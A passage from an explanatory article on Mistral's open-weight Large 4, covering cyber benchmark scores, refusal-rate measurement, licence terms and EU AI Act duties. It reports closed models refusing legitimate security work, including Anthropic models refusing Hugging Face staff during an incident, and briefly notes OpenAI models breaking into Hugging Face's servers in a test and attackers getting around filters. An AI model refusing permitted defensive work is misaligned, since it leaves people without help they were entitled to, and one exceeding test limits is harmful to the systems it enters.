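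The released Large 4 scores 51% on the index. In Mistral's chart, it is behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), about level with GLM-5.3 Flash (50%), and ahead of Kimi K3 (41%), GLM-5.3 (36%) and Beam (34%). The preview scored 50%, which Mistral said put it among the world's top five models, open or closed.

Refusals by other models partly explain that high position. The preview scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, the highest of any model, but Mistral adds that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Proving that a flaw exists can look much like preparing an attack, and the safety filters of some closed models block both. A near-zero score then results from the company's policy and doesn't measure the model's skill.

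Refusals can have a large effect on the whole index. If the three tests count equally, a model that refuses one of them completely cannot score more than 67%, and it needs an average of 75% on the other two to match the preview's 50%. The preview would have averaged 34% on those two. Artificial Analysis shows blocked attempts separately from successes, so readers can estimate a range for a model's score without refusals. That score would lie between its successes alone and its successes plus all its blocked attempts.

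Mistral replies that refusals are a real disadvantage for defenders. A security team often has to reproduce a flaw before deciding how urgent the repair is, and a model that refuses is no help, however skilled. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly get around the filters of closed models. Mistral's argument is a good reason for a company to count refusals when choosing a tool, but it does not show that Large 4 is better at security work than the models that refused. Refusals also cannot explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro score higher than Large 4.

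Other security tests rank the models very differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, although that model is near the bottom of Mistral's chart. Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 security-competition problems in Cybench, leaving about three unsolved, so Cybench can hardly separate the best models any more.

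Large 4's worst result comes from BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), an independent test of hacking skills. Each model works as an agent and attacks 100 practice websites and web services without seeing their source code. A target counts as solved only if the model proves four steps in a row. As of 25 November, Large 4 had solved 3 targets, Kimi K3.1 Pro 12, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21 and Claude Opus 5 22. The gap between 3 and 21 is far too large to be chance. Some of Large 4's failures could be refusals, since Mistral trained it to turn down requests for help with attacks, and the test gives no credit for partial progress.

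The harness also affects results in such tests. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models try to break into a company network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a model that had ranked 15th then matched the leader when the firm gave it an attack harness. A low rank for Large 4 in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with better software.

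Booz Allen has also tested how well Large 4 finds flaws in source code. In a statement that Mistral published with the weights, the firm said that Large 4 found as large a share of the flaws as other leading models, at an attractive cost. That share does not count false alarms, which can take up much of a security team's time, and the statement comes from a partner that Mistral chose to quote. Still, it is consistent with the Cyber Index result that Large 4 is good at examining code it can read. BB Arena suggests that the model is much weaker at probing a running system from outside.

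In offensive security tests on three new simulated networks, AISI found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

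## Open weights: the licence, the safeguards and EU law

Mistral publishes Large 4's parameters but not the data or software it used to train them. Almost anyone may use the parameters free of charge, except companies that sell access to the model. Large 4 probably counts as a model with "systemic risk" under EU law, which brings duties that apply whatever the licence.

### What Mistral released and what it kept

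The download contains the weights and the configuration file that software needs to run them. With these, a company can run the model, study its internal calculations and train it further. Mistral did not release the training data, the training code or the reinforcement learning tasks. A detailed technical report was still to come at the end of October, according to *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

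Mistral has kept its training data private before. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in December 2025, gave the company 0 for disclosing its main public datasets and 0 for describing its web crawling. Without that information, publishers cannot find out whether a model was trained on their books, and researchers cannot rule out that it was trained on test questions.

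This is the main difference between open weights and open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay private. Everyone must also be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose.

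Large 4 does not meet this definition, because Mistral withheld the training code and the information about the data, and because the licence restricts one kind of business. Large 3 did not meet it either, although its licence, Apache 2.0, is open source. Hivenet's *Open-weight vs open-source AI models and what you actually get* (2026) points out that a familiar software licence does not mean the whole AI system is open source. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* attributes part of the confusion to developers who apply software licences to models, which have different components from software. The Linux Foundation has written a licence specifically for models, OpenMDW, to make the terms more uniform.

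### The licence

The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short licence common in software. It allows people to use, change, retrain and share the model, commercially or not, but anyone who shares it must include the licence notice. Unsloth, for example, distributes its compressed copies under the same licence.

As an exception, a company that runs a "model as a service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of the model. The definition covers companies that let outsiders use the model through an API (a connection for other programs) or a hosted endpoint, if those outsiders have meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes services that only forward requests to a model someone else operates, and products that build the model into specific functions.

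| Use of Large 4 | Separate licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A bank runs it for its own programmers | No |
| A software firm builds it into a button that summarises contracts | No |
| A website forwards requests to a copy that another company operates | No |
| A cloud company sells access to its own copy | Yes |
| A firm sells an assistant that lets customers type whatever they like | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the licence does not define "meaningful control". KIberblick advises companies planning such a product to ask Mistral first.

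Apache 2.0 has no such exception. Any cloud company can download Large 3, sell access to it and charge less than Mistral does, provided it keeps the required notices. With Large 4, Mistral can refuse permission or ask for a share of the income. Maier considers this a reasonable business choice, and it is an understandable one for a company with large loans on its chips.

The new licence is still more generous to most businesses than Mistral's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025), which gave no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A large carmaker could not use a model under that licence even internally, but it can use Large 4 freely. A two-person start-up could host models under the earlier licence but cannot freely host Large 4. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is less restrictive for small hosts, since it requires a separate agreement only above $20 million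 in group revenue, but very large products must display the model's name.

The hosting clause also affects customers. Few organizations own a server that can hold Large 4, so most will need a host, and European cloud companies need Mistral's permission to host it, as American ones do. By the end of October, customers could use the model through Mistral, OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft Foundry. A customer who wants a different provider can probably rent an empty server and install the model there, because the cloud company would then be supplying only the hardware.

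### What the refusal rate measures

Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models.

| Model | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, released | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Mistral used the cyber-related prompts from three public tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The first two consist mostly of single requests for harmful help, such as writing malicious software. AgentHarm gives the model tools and a task with several steps, so the model has to recognize harm in the actions it is about to take as well as in its text.

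The cyber-related parts of these tests are small. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts in ten categories, and only ten of the prompts are about malware and hacking. If Mistral used those ten and weighted the three tests equally, one wrongly accepted request would lower the average by 3.3 points, almost the whole distance between 96.6% and 100%. Even with 100 prompts in total, the margin of error on the difference between Large 4 and Kimi K3 would be about 6 points, so their order could be chance, but the gap to DeepSeek V4 Pro would still be too large to be chance.

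An average rate is also a poor guide to how likely a persistent user is to succeed. If each of 20 differently worded requests had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 50%. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests will fail however often someone rewords them, but attackers choose the wordings that work.

A model that refused every request would also have a high refusal rate, so this figure should be read alongside one for legitimate requests. Mistral's evidence on legitimate requests is the model's score of 51% on the Cyber Index, which it could not have reached while refusing most defensive work. This is fairly good evidence that the model can distinguish harmful from legitimate requests in clear cases. In difficult cases, the request looks identical whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so a filter that uses only the text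 cannot tell them apart.

### Misuse during the preview

Maier reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in live traffic and is adjusting its safeguards. KIberblick describes the same warning more mildly, saying that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral does not appear to have published how many cases it saw, what the users were attempting or whether they succeeded.

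Mistral could see this misuse because the preview ran on its own servers, where it can also suspend an account or change a filter overnight. Organizations that run their own copy get improved safeguards only if they install a new version, and an attacker has no reason to do so. Anyone can retrain downloaded weights, so refusal rates don't limit what others can do with them.

The open release does not include the version with reduced moderation and stronger cyber abilities, which went to vetted partners and state authorities in October. Mistral has not published the results of the partners' and authorities' tests. These results are probably more informative about the risks of open weights than the refusal rate is, because they show what the model can do with weaker safeguards.

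### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Mistral's argument for open weights in security rests partly on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's staff first asked two of Anthropic's closed models for help, but the models refused many of the requests because of their safety rules, so the staff used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. A security team under attack cannot wait for a provider to review its case.

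Pierre Stock of Mistral adds that providers of closed models may limit how much a customer can use them, and that nobody can cut off access to weights that are already public. Privacy is another advantage. According to Stanciuc, some customers use Large 4 to run agents that look for ways to break into the customers' own applications. Few companies would want to keep the resulting list of weaknesses on someone else's servers.

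Open weights also give attackers the same model, with the same privacy and protection from being cut off. Developers cannot reverse a release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. Companies with closed models can also help defenders by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less, as Mistral did before the release. Such a programme would have helped Hugging Face if its staff had been approved in advance, but it would not protect a customer from a government order like the one Anthropic received in June.

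Large 4 probably gives attackers little that they lacked, because people could already download stronger Chinese models and Large 4 did badly in the one independent test of attacks on running websites. Defenders also benefit less, since Hugging Face found a suitable open model without Mistral's help. The release most helps organizations that cannot or will not use Chinese models, and criminals are unlikely to be among them. Stock encourages organizations to be wary of Chinese models, arguing that a model could have been altered to leak a company's secrets and that Chinese models may become subject to export controls.

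This release probably helps defenders slightly more than attackers. The argument would not apply to a future Mistral model that was better at attacks than any other model available for download.

### Is Large 4 above the EU's threshold?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model is legally presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

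Mistral's run passed the threshold if the chips achieved about 20% of their 16-bit peak over the reported two months, or about 30% if pre-training took only 40 days. DeepSeek's 35% would have been enough in both cases.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's total training compute includes pre-training and later work such as reinforcement learning and generating artificial training text, as long as that work was meant to improve the model's capabilities. The three weeks of reinforcement learning before the release therefore count towards the total.

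Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, though a short run with poor utilisation would put it below. Mistral has the exact numbers. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model that is below the threshold in the stricter group because of its capabilities or reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have wide reach.

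### The duties, and why the licence does not remove them

The Act has four duties for all general-purpose models and four more for those with systemic risk.

| Duty | Which models | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | all | yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Inform companies that build on the model | all | yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
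| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | all | no |
| Publish a summary of the training content | all | no |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | systemic risk | no |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | systemic risk | no |
| Record and report serious incidents | systemic risk | no |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | systemic risk | no |

The exemption would therefore not apply to Large 4 if the model is above the threshold, and it probably would not apply below the threshold either. The Act reserves it for models under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines list restrictions that disqualify a licence, including a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses. Mistral requires this of hosting companies. The 2025 licence would fail for a similar reason because of its revenue limit, while Apache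 2.0 should qualify. So Mistral has the first four duties in any case, and the other four apply only if Large 4 is above the threshold.

Some of these duties are poorly suited to open weights. Protecting the parameters from theft made sense until 29 October, when they became free to download. Incident reporting is harder when Mistral cannot see how others use the model, and it covers only serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The misuse Mistral saw during the preview may have been far less serious.

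Companies that adapt Large 4 will rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of Large 4's training compute is about 3.3 to 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 12 to 23 days on all 3,800 GPUs at 35% utilisation. A bank that trains the model on its own documents for a weekend would use far less.

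### Enforcement and what Mistral has published

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The preview opened two months after that, so Large 4 has no transition period. The Commission's AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, but this would have little effect on copies already downloaded.

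The changes to the Act under discussion in 2026, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as the Digital Omnibus, were mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The proposal did not change the compute threshold, the duties in the table or the date when the Commission's powers over model providers begin. It would give the AI Office more responsibility for products that a company builds on its own model, including Mistral's chat assistant.

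A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Mistral planned its training in advance, so if it expected to pass the threshold, the notification was due well before the preview. Mistral does not appear to have said whether it sent one. This is little evidence either way, because providers send notifications to the Commission, not the public. The Act does, however, require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

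Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signatories whose models have systemic risk agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of its release. Most of the report can remain confidential.

The Act does require Mistral to publish a summary of the training content, and the Commission expects it by the time a model reaches the market. The official template includes the main datasets and, for larger companies, the top 10% of the internet domains they collected text from, by amount of content. Mistral seems not to have published a summary for Large 4 by early December 2026. A summary would give publishers and researchers their first real information about what Large 4 was trained on, though it would not be detailed enough to make the model open source.
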